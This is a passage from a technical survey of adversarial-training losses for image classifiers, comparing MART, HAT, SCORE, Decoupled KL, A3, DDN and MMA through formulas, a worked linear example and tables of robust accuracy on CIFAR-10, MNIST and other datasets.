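Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) introduced Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They trained a small network with PGD until it classified 87% of the training images correctly, then retrained it while treating selected images differently. Leaving the misclassified 13% unperturbed lowered robust accuracy drastically, while leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed lowered it only slightly. Using a weaker attack on the misclassified images barely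 changed robust accuracy, but adding a KL penalty to their loss raised it considerably. They concluded that the loss on these images matters more than the strength of the attack.

The MART loss for one example is

−log p_y(x + δ) − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x + δ)) + β · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

The perturbation comes from ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy, so the search uses the correct label. The first term is the worst-case loss. The second penalises the probability given to the most likely wrong class. When the correct class has a probability of 0.5, this term is 0.06 if nine other classes share the rest equally and 0.69 if one class has all of it. The third is the TRADES penalty, multiplied by the total probability the network gives to wrong classes on the clean image.

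For the linear example with its original label of +1, that probability is 0.047. At β = 6, the penalty falls from 1.84 in TRADES to 0.09, so most of the loss on this easy example comes from the first two terms, which add up to 0.95. With the label −1, the attack raises the score to 5.5 and the first two terms add up to 11.0. The loss now pushes the model strongly towards the correct class, and the penalty has 95% of its full weight.

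The loss has no separate term for clean accuracy. The gradient also passes through the factor 1 − p_y(x), so the network can reduce the penalty by raising the probability of the correct class on the clean image, but this is a weak substitute for a loss term on clean images.

*InfoAT*, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), instead weights examples by the entropy of the clean prediction, which is highest when the network gives every class the same probability. In the linear example the entropy is 0.19 whichever label is correct, so a confident mistake gets the same weight as a confident correct answer. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) gives more weight to examples near the decision boundary, which is closer to the margin methods in a later section.

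### MART under stronger attacks

Wang, Zou and colleagues reported that a WideResNet-34-10 trained with MART had 57.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at the end of training, compared with 53.2% for TRADES and 49.3% for worst-case training. Clean accuracy was 84.2% for both MART and TRADES, and 87.3% for worst-case training. MART's lead over TRADES was 4.2 points at the end of training but 2.2 points at each method's best checkpoint, so about half of the final lead came from a smaller decline late in training.

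They also checked for gradient masking. Stronger attacks succeeded more often than weaker ones, as did attacks with access to the network compared with transferred ones, and a gradient-free attack did no better than PGD. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) later used a stronger set of attacks and found a problem that these checks had missed. In their paper, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, the accuracy of one very large network trained with MART and extra images fell from 71.1% under 20-step PGD to 60.6% under the stronger attacks.

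The table compares three re-evaluations. Gowal and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 and tested it with parts of AutoAttack and another strong attack. *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) each trained a ResNet-18 and tested it with AutoAttack. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, as percentages.

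| Loss | Gowal and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Gonçalves and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training | 84.9 / 50.8 | 83.8 / 47.7 | 85.0 / 44.3 |
| TRADES | 82.7 / 51.9 | 82.5 / 48.9 | 84.0 / 47.0 |
| MART | 80.5 / 51.9 | 82.2 / 48.0 | 81.9 / 45.9 |

MART loses its lead over TRADES in all three columns and has the lowest clean accuracy in each. It is still slightly more robust than worst-case training, but worst-case training with a larger perturbation budget can match it. When Gowal and colleagues raised that budget from 8/255 to 9.6/255, they got 83.6% clean accuracy and 51.8% robust accuracy at 8/255. This robust accuracy is within 0.1 points of MART's, and the clean accuracy is three points higher.

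The method used to search for perturbations also explains some of the differences between losses. Gowal and colleagues kept the TRADES loss but searched for perturbations with the cross-entropy, as MART does. Robust accuracy rose from 51.9% to 52.8%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. With 500,000 extra images, however, the original TRADES search gave higher robust accuracy (59.5% compared with 59.0%).

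MART might be more useful on harder datasets, where networks misclassify more training images. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Gonçalves and colleagues measured 16.9% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 with MART, 16.4% with worst-case training and 14.8% with TRADES. On CIFAR-100, Dong and colleagues found MART 1.4 points ahead of TRADES under AutoAttack, but Gonçalves and colleagues found it 0.9 points behind.

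Dong and colleagues also object that MART gives its penalty the most weight when the network misclassifies the clean image, even though the clean prediction is then a bad target for the perturbed image. In the linear example with the label −1, the penalty pulls the clean score up towards 5.5, deeper into the wrong class, and the first two terms have to overcome this pull.

Their alternative, Universal Inverse Adversarial Training (UIAT), perturbs images in the direction that lowers the loss and uses the network's predictions on the perturbed images as targets. To save time, all images of a class share one such perturbation. A ResNet-18 reached 85.0% clean accuracy and 49.1% under AutoAttack. The gain in robustness over TRADES is only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but 2.6 points on CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy also rises by 5.2 points. However, TRADES was more robust at test budgets above the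 training budget of 8/255.

### Helper-based training: a label beyond the ball

Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT) aims to reduce unnecessarily large margins. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary too far away in some adversarial directions, which lowers clean accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same effect. Ding and colleagues' L2 measurements are consistent with it. After training with a budget of 0.5, they found that a quarter of the test images needed a perturbation longer than 1.0 to be misclassified.

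HAT adds a third term to TRADES:

−log p_y(x) + β · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) − γ · log p_h(x + 2δ).

The helper example, x + 2δ, lies in the same direction from x as the adversarial example x + δ but twice as far away, so it is outside the ball when δ uses the full budget. Its label h is the class that a separate network with standard training assigns to x + δ. That network is easy to fool, so h is usually a wrong class. Training thus keeps the original prediction stable up to ε but lets it change before 2ε.

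In the linear example at ε = 0.5, the helper example is (0, −0.5), the same point that worst-case training at ε = 1 used with the label +1. HAT labels it −1 if the ordinary network is fooled. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's code, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, uses β = 2.5 and γ = 0.5. With these values, a learning rate of 1 and b fixed at zero, one update increases the margin from 0.6000 to 0.6093 and brings the clean score to 3.027. Without the helper term, the margin would increase to 0.6104 and the clean score would be 3.018.

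HAT limits the margin of an easy example unless the ordinary network also classifies x + δ correctly. In that case, h is the correct label and the extra term pushes the boundary further out. HAT does not treat misclassified examples differently. The TRADES penalty applies to them at full strength, and the helper term is useful only if the ordinary network supplies a good label.

The gain in clean accuracy holds up under AutoAttack. The table gives Dong and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18, again as clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

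| Dataset, L∞ 8/255 | TRADES | HAT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5 / 48.9 | 84.9 / 48.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.4 / 23.1 | 58.7 / 23.3 |
| SVHN | 90.6 / 52.6 | 92.1 / 52.1 |

HAT therefore adds between 1.4 and 4.4 points of clean accuracy with little or no change in robustness. At larger training budgets, it improves robustness instead. At 12/255, HAT raised robust accuracy from 31.8% to 33.3%, while clean accuracy was about the same for both methods. These results are not fully independent, because Moosavi-Dezfooli is an author of both papers.

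Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli also report an L2 result for HAT. A PreActResNet-18 trained with HAT on CIFAR-10 and synthetic images, at an L2 budget of 128/255, reached 90.6% clean accuracy and 76.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. Gowal and colleagues reached 90.9% and 74.5% with TRADES and a much larger network, but without extra images. The result shows that HAT works in an L2 ball, but not how much the helper term adds, because the two networks differ in both size and training data. Measuring the term's contribution would require training the same network with γ = 0.

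The helper term requires extra passes for each batch and a network trained in the ordinary way. In Dong and colleagues' timings, HAT took 56% longer per epoch than TRADES on a ResNet-18 and 14% longer on a WideResNet-34.

### SCORE: a distance instead of KL

Pang and colleagues introduced the self-consistent robust error (SCORE) in 2022 to address the problem, described in the second section, that the true label may change within the ball. The usual robust loss keeps the label of x, so it penalises even a network that reproduces the true class probabilities exactly. SCORE instead compares the prediction at x + δ with the true probabilities at the same point.

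Nobody knows those probabilities, so training needs a bound. With q for the true probabilities and D for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality,

D( q(x + δ), p(x + δ) ) ≤ D( q(x + δ), q(x) ) + D( q(x), p(x) ) + D( p(x), p(x + δ) ).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network's weights. The second is the error on the clean input, and the third is a penalty for changing the prediction, as in TRADES. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, but Euclidean distance does, and its square satisfies the same bound up to a factor of three. Wang and colleagues, in *Generalist++*, describe the resulting method as TRADES with squared error in place of KL:

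−log p_y(x) + β · max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of ‖p(x) − p(x + δ)‖₂².

In the linear example at ε = 0.5, the squared error is 0.218 and the KL divergence is 0.307, but the difference in their gradients matters more. Changing from KL to squared error reduces the useful gradient on the perturbed prediction by only 6%, while it reduces by 47% the gradient that makes the clean prediction less confident. This should help clean accuracy on easy examples at a given β.

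Squared error between two lists of probabilities also never exceeds 2, whereas KL has no upper limit. If a large budget lets an attacker take the score from 3 to −5, the gradient with respect to the perturbed score is 0.95 for KL and 0.03 for squared error. Examples that the network can't defend therefore contribute little to the squared-error penalty's gradient. This keeps them from dominating training, but it also does little to help the network learn to defend them. Neither penalty uses the true label, so the clean loss has to correct any wrong clean predictions.

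A value of β tuned for KL is unlikely to suit squared error, because the two penalties have different scales. A fair comparison requires tuning β separately for each.

### Decoupled KL: repairing the gradient

Cui and colleagues took another route in 2023 with the Decoupled KL loss. They kept the KL divergence but separated its effects on the clean and the perturbed logits. Write a_jk for the difference between the logits of classes j and k on the clean input, and b_jk for the same difference on the perturbed input. The KL penalty then has exactly the same gradient as

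¼ Σ p_j(x) p_k(x) (a_jk − b_jk)² − Σ p_k(x) log p_k(x + δ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of classes. In that sum, training treats the products p_j(x)p_k(x) and the perturbed differences b_jk as constants, so it moves only the clean logits. In the second sum it treats p(x) as a constant and moves only the perturbed logits. The second sum is cross-entropy with the clean prediction as a soft label.

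The squared term has two weaknesses. It changes the clean prediction to match the perturbed one but never the reverse, and its weights almost vanish when the network is confident, whether or not its prediction is correct. The product of the two probabilities is 0.045 in the linear example and would be 0.0025 at a clean score of 6.

In the improved version, the squared term also moves the perturbed logits. In the linear example, this makes the push on the perturbed score 34% stronger if both parts keep a weight of 1. The improved version also computes the weights from probabilities averaged over all examples of a class, rather than from each example's own probabilities. If the average probability of the correct class were 0.7, the product would be 0.21 for every example of that class. Easy examples therefore keep a substantial penalty, and the weight on a confident mistake no longer depends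 on that example's probabilities alone.

Even with this change, the penalty still pulls the clean and perturbed logits together when both predict the wrong class. With class averages, it also pulls harder on the clean logits of easy examples, which could reduce clean accuracy. Weighting the two parts separately can limit this.

Networks trained with SCORE and with the improved KL loss have ranked highly under AutoAttack on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. Those networks were also trained on large sets of synthetic images, so their ranks do not isolate the effect of the losses.

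### Activation scaling in 2026

Gonçalves and colleagues propose Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3), which works with worst-case training, TRADES or MART. It inserts a small module near the end of the network that can scale the activations up or down. Training adds two terms to the chosen loss:

L + max( CE(attenuated, perturbed input) − CE(amplified), 0 ) + 5 · (contrastive loss).

CE is the cross-entropy with the correct label. The middle term includes an example only while attenuating its activations (scaling them down) gives a higher loss than amplifying them (scaling them up). It can therefore exclude an example that the network still misclassifies. The contrastive loss pulls the attenuated logits of the clean and perturbed images together and pushes them away from the amplified logits. At test time, the network uses only attenuation.

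A3 had the highest AutoAttack accuracy among the nine or so add-on modules and baselines compared on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy without and with the module.

| Main loss, L∞ 8/255 | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training | 44.3 → 47.3 | 48.2 → 51.6 |
| TRADES | 47.0 → 49.3 | 49.3 → 51.4 |
| MART | 45.9 → 47.3 | 48.5 → 50.6 |

Clean accuracy changed by less than one point in each case. But PGD again overestimates the gain in robustness. With worst-case training on the ResNet-18, A3 raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack.

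When the module was switched off after training, accuracy under AutoAttack was still 46.7%, so 2.4 of the 3.0 points gained remained, but accuracy under PGD dropped from 58.7% to 51.6%. Most of the gain under AutoAttack therefore comes from training with the extra losses, while most of the gain under PGD comes from the scaling itself, which may make gradients less useful to the attack.

A3's gain also looks smaller against a stronger baseline. Dong and colleagues reached 48.9% with plain TRADES on a ResNet-18, almost two points above the TRADES baseline here and 0.4 points below TRADES with A3. HAT also reached 48.9%, with about one point more clean accuracy than TRADES with A3. Someone training for L2 robustness has more reason to try HAT's helper term first, since it has at least been run at an L2 budget of 128/255.

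## Training on the nearest misclassified point: DDN

Worst-case training, TRADES and most of their variants search a ball of radius ε around every example. Rony and colleagues instead look for the nearest point that the network misclassifies and train on that. Finding it means solving the minimum-norm problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to the network misclassifying x + δ and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

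The length of the solution is the example's margin.

### The Carlini–Wagner penalty

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the misclassification constraint with a penalty. Their attack aims for a chosen wrong class. When any wrong class will do, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + C · max( Z_y(x + δ) − max over k ≠ y of Z_k(x + δ), 0 ),

where Z_k is the logit of class k. The penalty measures how far the correct class leads its strongest rival, and it vanishes when the lead is gone. A change of variables keeps the pixel values in range.

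The constant C is hard to choose. In the linear example, a perturbation of length t straight towards the boundary gives an objective value of t² + C(3 − 5t) for t up to 0.6, where it reaches the boundary. With C = 0.2, the minimum is at t = 0.5, where the classifier is still correct. The minimum reaches the boundary only if C is at least 0.24. For any linear classifier, the smallest constant that works is twice the distance to the boundary divided by ‖w‖, so it depends on the distance that the attack is meant to find. It also depends on the scale of the logits, and doubling w in the example halves the smallest constant to 0.12.

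Carlini and Wagner found that a very large C is also a poor choice, because the first steps then optimize only for misclassification and the search ends at a longer perturbation than necessary. They therefore used binary search to choose C, trying 20 values with 10,000 gradient steps for each. Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST with nine values and found that the best constant ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), depending on the image. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values, as the linear formula would suggest for networks with larger margins.

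### DDN step by step

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) has no penalty and no constant C. It uses the gradient only to choose the direction of the perturbation, and sets the length by checking whether the network's answer is wrong:

1. Start with δ = 0 and a search length r = 1.
2. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy at x + δ, and add αg/‖g‖ to δ.
3. If the network misclassified the point before this step, multiply r by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
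4. Rescale δ to length r.
5. Clip each value of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1, and round it to one of 256 levels if the result must be a valid 8-bit image.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the search has taken K steps, then return the shortest perturbation that caused an error.

DDN always rescales the perturbation to the surface of a sphere, even if that lengthens it, whereas PGD rescales it only when it leaves the ball. DDN also divides the gradient by its norm, which solves a problem that Carlini and Wagner had with cross-entropy. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original image and one half at the closest adversarial example, so no single value of C suited the whole search.

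Rony and colleagues use γ = 0.05 and reduce the step size α from 1 to 0.01 during the search. They base γ on the image format. After 100 reductions of 5%, a length of 1 shrinks to about 0.006, roughly the size of a one-level change in one pixel value.

The table shows the search on the linear example with γ = 0.05 and without clipping. No input with both values between 0 and 1 has a negative score, so a clipped search would find no misclassified point.

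| Step | Length of δ | Score at x + δ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | correct |
| 1 | 1.050 | −2.25 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.998 | −1.99 | wrong |
| 3 | 0.948 | −1.74 | wrong |
| 11 | 0.629 | −0.14 | wrong |
| 12 | 0.597 | 0.01 | correct |
| 13 | 0.627 | −0.14 | wrong |

From step 11 on, the perturbation alternates between the two sides of the boundary. Shrinking by 5% and then growing by 5% multiplies its length by 0.9975, so it gets slightly shorter with each pair of steps. The shortest perturbation found that causes an error has length 0.601 after 47 steps and 0.6002 after 88, compared with a true margin of 0.6.

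The direction is right from the first step here because w is the same everywhere. On a deep network, DDN has to correct the direction along the way. Suppose the perturbation were (0.8, −0.6), parallel to the boundary. One step with α = 1 and r = 1.05 would turn it to (0.15, −1.04), halfway towards the best direction, and the score would drop from 3.0 to −0.71.

### Speed

Rony and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset, using one graphics card and networks with standard training. Each cell gives the median L2 length of the perturbations, then the running time.

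| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 100 steps, one constant | DDN, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.41, 14 minutes | 1.64, 1.7 seconds | 1.45, 1.5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.145, 30 minutes | 0.162, 4.6 seconds | 0.133, 4.7 seconds |
| ImageNet | 0.398, 35 hours | 0.959, 5 minutes | 0.323, 10 minutes |

At the CIFAR-10 speeds, attacking all 50,000 training images once would take about 25 hours with the full Carlini–Wagner attack and four minutes with DDN. The Carlini–Wagner attack could be shortened by using fewer steps per constant, and Carlini and Wagner found that 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the optimum. But nine searches of 1,000 steps would still take 90 times as many steps as DDN.

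DeepFool is even faster than DDN, and the median L2 norm of its perturbations on ImageNet was lower, at 0.266. But it is a poor choice for adversarial training because it does badly on the robust networks that such training is meant to produce. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with DDN, DeepFool's median was 1.12, compared with 0.82 for DDN with 1,000 steps.

### The training loss

DDN training uses the ordinary cross-entropy at the point that the attack finds. If that point is further away than ε, the method first pulls it back along a straight line to distance ε. With δ_D for the perturbation that DDN returns, the loss for one example is

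−log p_y( x + s·δ_D ), where s = min(1, ε/‖δ_D‖).

The budget is therefore only an upper limit. If an example's margin is smaller than the budget, the perturbation is only as large as needed to make the network misclassify it. The table compares the losses for the linear example with its true label, +1, and with the label −1, which makes the clean prediction wrong.

| Label | ε | Worst-case loss | DDN loss |
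|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| +1 | 1 | 2.127 | 0.693 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 5.504 | about 3.05 |
| −1 | 1 | 8.000 | about 3.05 |

At ε = 0.5, DDN finds the boundary at a distance of 0.6 and moves the point back to 0.5, where the worst-case search also ends. At ε = 1, worst-case training continues to a score of −2, while DDN stays just past the boundary, where both classes have a probability of about one half. When the clean prediction is already wrong, DDN shortens the search length at every step, so training uses a nearly unmodified input.

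This changes which examples dominate the training. On a ten-class problem, a correctly classified example has a DDN loss of at most about ln 10 = 2.30, because the correct class is still tied for the highest probability at the boundary. The worst-case loss has no such limit. For example, one DDN update of the linear classifier at ε = 1, with a learning rate of 1 and b fixed at zero, raises the margin from 0.600 to 0.609 and the clean score from 3.0 to 3.045. The corresponding worst-case update raises the margin further, to 0.616, but lowers the clean score to 2.87.

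DDN training also removes the incentive to shrink the weights, which caused the collapse described in the second section. The score at the boundary is zero whatever the size of the weights, so shrinking them has no benefit.

However, the loss is a poor measure of progress. At ε = 1, the linear classifier has a DDN loss of 0.693 whether its margin is 0.1 or 0.9. The average length of the perturbations that DDN finds on held-out images is a better measure.

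### The missing guarantee

Danskin's theorem supports worst-case training because the perturbation maximises the loss inside the ball. DDN's perturbation doesn't maximise the loss, so the theorem doesn't apply to an update at that point. A different argument, given in the next section, links such updates to the margin. We can also conclude little about the rest of the ball from a low DDN loss, even if the attack has found the nearest misclassified point exactly.

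Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the guarantees of worst-case training, but they argue that worst-case training only approximates the maximum in practice, so experiments should decide between the two. This is fair on theoretical grounds, since PGD on a deep network doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions either.

DDN and PGD fail in different ways. Suppose the nearest misclassified point is at a distance of 0.3, DDN finds only one at 0.8 in another direction, and ε is 0.5. Training then uses a point at 0.5 in that other direction, which the network may easily classify correctly, and misses the error at 0.3. PGD could also miss this error, but it spends all its steps searching within ε. If DDN finds no misclassified point at all, it returns the clean image, as Ding and colleagues point out, and the example contributes nothing to robustness. A failed PGD search still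 returns a perturbed image.

### The experiments

Rony and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with ε = 2.4 and a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1, using 100 DDN steps per update. To save time on CIFAR-10, they trained on clean images for 200 epochs and then with DDN for only 30. By the pass count in the third section, this still takes as much computation as about 3,230 epochs of ordinary training, twice as much as 200 epochs of seven-step PGD.

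They attacked each network with Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and 1,000-step DDN and kept the shortest perturbation for each image. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on networks that Mądry and colleagues had released. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at a smaller L2 budget | At a larger L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DDN | 99.0 | 87.2 (at 1.5) | 74.8 (at 2.0) |
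| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 98.5 | 67.3 (at 1.5) | 38.6 (at 2.0) |
| CIFAR-10, DDN | 89.0 | 67.6 (at 0.5) | 39.9 (at 1.0) |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.3 | 56.1 (at 0.5) | 24.4 (at 1.0) |

The DDN networks outperform those of Mądry and colleagues in every comparison, by 11.5 points on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5. However, Mądry and colleagues trained against L∞ perturbations, so the two sets of networks differ in both training norm and objective. A network trained against L2 perturbations should do better against L2 attacks whichever loss it uses, so these results can't show that DDN training beats worst-case training.

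PGD overestimated how well Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network withstands L2 attacks. Better attacks reduce its accuracy to 38.6% at a budget of 2.0, although it had seemed fairly robust even at 4.5 under PGD.

Ding and colleagues make a fairer comparison possible, because they tested the released DDN networks alongside their own L2-trained PGD networks. They used their combination of direct and transferred PGD attacks. These are the CIFAR-10 results, as percentages:

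| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | L2 0.5 | L2 1.0 | L2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, ε = 1 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.0 | 66.5 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| PGD, ε = 0.5 | WideResNet-28-4 | 89.1 | 65.6 | 33.2 | 2.3 |
| PGD, ε = 1 | WideResNet-28-4 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 46.1 | 11.9 |

DDN training's 11.5-point lead at a budget of 0.5 has shrunk to less than one point over PGD training at ε = 0.5, and PGD training at ε = 1 is slightly ahead. At a budget of 1.0, DDN training still has 5.8 points more robust accuracy than the PGD network with the same clean accuracy. But the DDN network is two and a half times as wide and has about six times as many weights, which could account for the difference.

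The DDN network loses even that advantage when compared with a larger PGD network. MadryLab's ResNet-50, trained with L2 PGD at ε = 0.5, has higher clean accuracy by 1.8 points and higher robust accuracy by 3.6 points at ε = 0.5 and 1.2 points at ε = 1.0. MadryLab used a weaker attack than the combination used by Ding and colleagues, but these results give no sign that DDN training produces a more robust CIFAR-10 network than ordinary L2 PGD.

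The clearer difference is that DDN training loses less clean accuracy at a large ε. With ε = 1, its clean accuracy matches that of PGD training with ε = 0.5, while both PGD networks trained with ε = 1 fell to between 81% and 84%. The linear example predicts this, since raising ε doesn't change the DDN loss on examples whose margins are already smaller. The 200 epochs of clean training may also have helped. But DDN training is less robust at larger attack budgets. At a budget of 1.0, its accuracy is 7 points below that of PGD training with the same ε.

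DDN training looks better on MNIST. In Ding and colleagues' tests, it had 99.0% clean accuracy and 77.7% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.0, compared with 98.8% and 72.7% for PGD training at ε = 2. At a budget of 3.0, robust accuracy was 25.4% for DDN and 14.2% for PGD. Again the DDN network was larger, and its training budget was 2.4 instead of 2.0. Some of the perturbations needed to fool it also turned the digit into a different one, such as a 0 into a 6.

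Rony and colleagues took first place for untargeted attacks with DDN in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Their robust model came third in the track that a TRADES entry won.

### Attacks that could replace DDN

The training loss requires only a short perturbation that causes an error, so any fast minimum-norm attack can replace DDN. Several newer attacks, including ALMA (an augmented Lagrangian method) and primal–dual gradient descent (PDGD), again use a penalty but adjust its constant during a single search instead of restarting for each value. Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) is closer to DDN and adjusts the perturbation's length according to whether the last point was misclassified.

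*AttackBench* (2024) scores attacks out of 100 by how close their perturbations come to the shortest that any tested attack found. On one network, with about 1,000 steps, ALMA scored 98.9, DDN 98.0, PDGD 97.9 and FMN 97.6. On another, ALMA scored 98.4 and the other three between 96.4 and 96.8. Implementation can matter more than the choice of method. On the first network, another implementation of DDN scored 93.3, and another of FMN scored 66.2.

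Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used an algorithm to select the best combination of attacks for a fixed amount of computation. For L2, it selected ALMA, PDGD and their own attack, APGD-min, but not DDN. The algorithm favors attacks that succeed where the others fail, so DDN may still work well alone, as an attack used for training must.

APGD-min sets its first search length from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, which could save steps in training. DDN always starts at 1, and on the linear example it needs 11 steps to come within 5% of 0.6, the distance such an estimate gives immediately.

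Neither comparison used the attacks for training, and both allowed hundreds of steps per image. An attack that does better with 1,000 steps may not do better with 20 or 50, where saving time would matter most for training. A useful test before replacing DDN is to run it and the alternative on a few hundred training images, using a partly trained robust network and the intended number of steps, then compare the median perturbation lengths and the share of images on which each attack fails.

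## Enlarging each example's margin: MMA and related objectives

DDN training updates the network at the nearest misclassified point. Rony and colleagues had no theorem linking such updates to robustness, but Ding and colleagues proved one when they developed MMA, which increases the margin directly. Their theorem also largely covers DDN updates on examples whose margins are below the DDN budget.

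### The objective and its cap

With d_θ(x, y) for an example's margin under the weights θ, the MMA objective is

min over θ of Σ_correct max(0, d_max − d_θ(x, y)) + c · Σ_wrong L(θ, x, y).

The first sum runs over the training examples the network classifies correctly, and the second over those it misclassifies. L is the cross-entropy, and the constant c balances the two sums. A correctly classified example contributes the amount by which its margin falls short of the cap d_max. The linear example has a margin of 0.6, so it contributes 0.4 if d_max is 1 and nothing if d_max is 0.5. Misclassified examples have no margin to enlarge, so the network trains on them unperturbed.

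Standard adversarial training uses the same budget, ε, for every example, while MMA trains on each example at the distance where the network currently fails, up to a cap, d_max. This distance grows as training succeeds, so Ding and colleagues usually set d_max higher than they would set ε.

### The gradient of a margin

Danskin's theorem can apply to worst-case training because the ball of allowed perturbations doesn't depend on the weights θ. The margin is the length of the shortest perturbation that causes an error. Its constraint set, the perturbations that cause an error, changes with θ, so Danskin's theorem doesn't cover it.

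A short calculation gets around the problem. Let s be the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, so that s is zero on the decision boundary, and let δ* be the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary. If the weights change by a small amount dθ, the nearest boundary point moves by some dδ. The new point is also on the boundary, so

∇_θ s · dθ + ∇_x s · dδ = 0.

The shortest perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, so δ* points exactly opposite to ∇_x s. Only movement along δ* changes its length to first order, and that change is −∇_x s · dδ / ‖∇_x s‖. By the equation above, this equals ∇_θ s · dθ / ‖∇_x s‖. The gradient of the margin is therefore

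∇_θ d_θ = ∇_θ s / ‖∇_x s‖₂, with both gradients taken at x + δ*.

To enlarge an example's margin, training has to raise the correct class's lead over the other classes at the nearest point on the decision boundary. Training can hold δ*, the perturbation that reaches this point, fixed while doing so, just as worst-case training holds its perturbation fixed.

In the linear example, the nearest boundary point is (0.24, −0.18) and ‖w‖ is 5, so the margin's gradient with respect to w is (0.048, −0.036). Differentiating the margin w·x/‖w‖ directly gives the same result. This gradient is perpendicular to w, so a small step along it rotates the boundary rather than lengthening w, which would leave the margin unchanged.

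*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) proves this formula for every norm from L1 to L∞, with a matching norm in the denominator. An earlier version published by Ding and colleagues lacks a minus sign that their proof requires. In the linear example, their printed formula gives (−0.048, 0.036), and following that would shrink the margin, but their training algorithm goes in the right direction.

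The result requires a single nearest boundary point and a smooth loss. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove the weaker result that some change in the weights both lowers the loss at δ* and enlarges the margin. If two boundary points are equally close, moving one away may bring the other closer. An attack may also find a point that is only locally nearest. Xu and colleagues note that the formula still holds at such a point, but describes the distance to that point, not the margin.

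### From the formula to a training loss

The lead s depends only on the strongest wrong class, so its gradient jumps whenever a different class becomes the strongest. Ding and colleagues found that this made the gradients unstable. They replaced the highest wrong logit with a smooth maximum over all the wrong classes, which gives the soft logit margin:

s_soft = z_y − log Σ_{k ≠ y} exp(z_k),

where z_k is the logit of class k. This quantity is zero exactly where the correct class has a probability of one half. With ten classes, it is lower than s by at most log 9 ≈ 2.20. The soft boundary is never further from the image than the real one, so pushing it away raises a lower bound on the margin. An image with class probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the correct class first, has a soft margin of zero even though the network classifies it correctly. With two classes, the soft and real boundaries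 coincide.

The soft version also lets MMA use ordinary cross-entropy. The gradient of the cross-entropy equals the gradient of −s_soft multiplied by the total probability of the wrong classes. That probability is one half everywhere on the soft boundary, so a cross-entropy update at x + δ* goes in the direction that increases s_soft there.

MMA leaves out the division by ‖∇_x s‖, which varies between examples. Xu and colleagues object that MMA therefore doesn't properly follow the margin gradient. Each example's gradient still points in the right direction, but examples whose scores change steeply at the boundary get too much weight in the batch.

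The final loss also includes the clean loss, with a weight of one third. For each example, it is one of the following:

- L(x), if the network misclassifies x.
- ⅓ L(x) + ⅔ L(x + δ*), if the network is correct and the margin is below d_max.
- ⅓ L(x), if the network is correct and the margin has reached d_max.

In the linear example, the clean loss is 0.049 and the loss at the boundary is 0.693. With d_max = 1, the combined loss is 0.049/3 + 2 × 0.693/3 = 0.478. One update with a learning rate of 1 and b fixed at zero raises the margin from 0.600 to 0.606 and the clean score from 3.0 to 3.04. With d_max = 0.5, only the clean term remains, so the loss is 0.016. The same update then leaves the margin at 0.600.

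### Finding the boundary

MMA needs an approximation of δ* for each correctly classified image in every batch. Ding and colleagues use Adaptive Norm PGD (AN-PGD), which runs PGD once to find a direction and then adjusts the length:

1. Look up the budget stored for this image and run PGD within that radius.
2. If the network still classifies the perturbed image correctly, search further out along the same line, up to 1.05 × d_max. Otherwise, search between the perturbed image and the original.
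3. Halve the search interval ten times, each time keeping the half that contains the boundary.
4. Return the perturbation of that length, and store the length as the image's budget for the next epoch.

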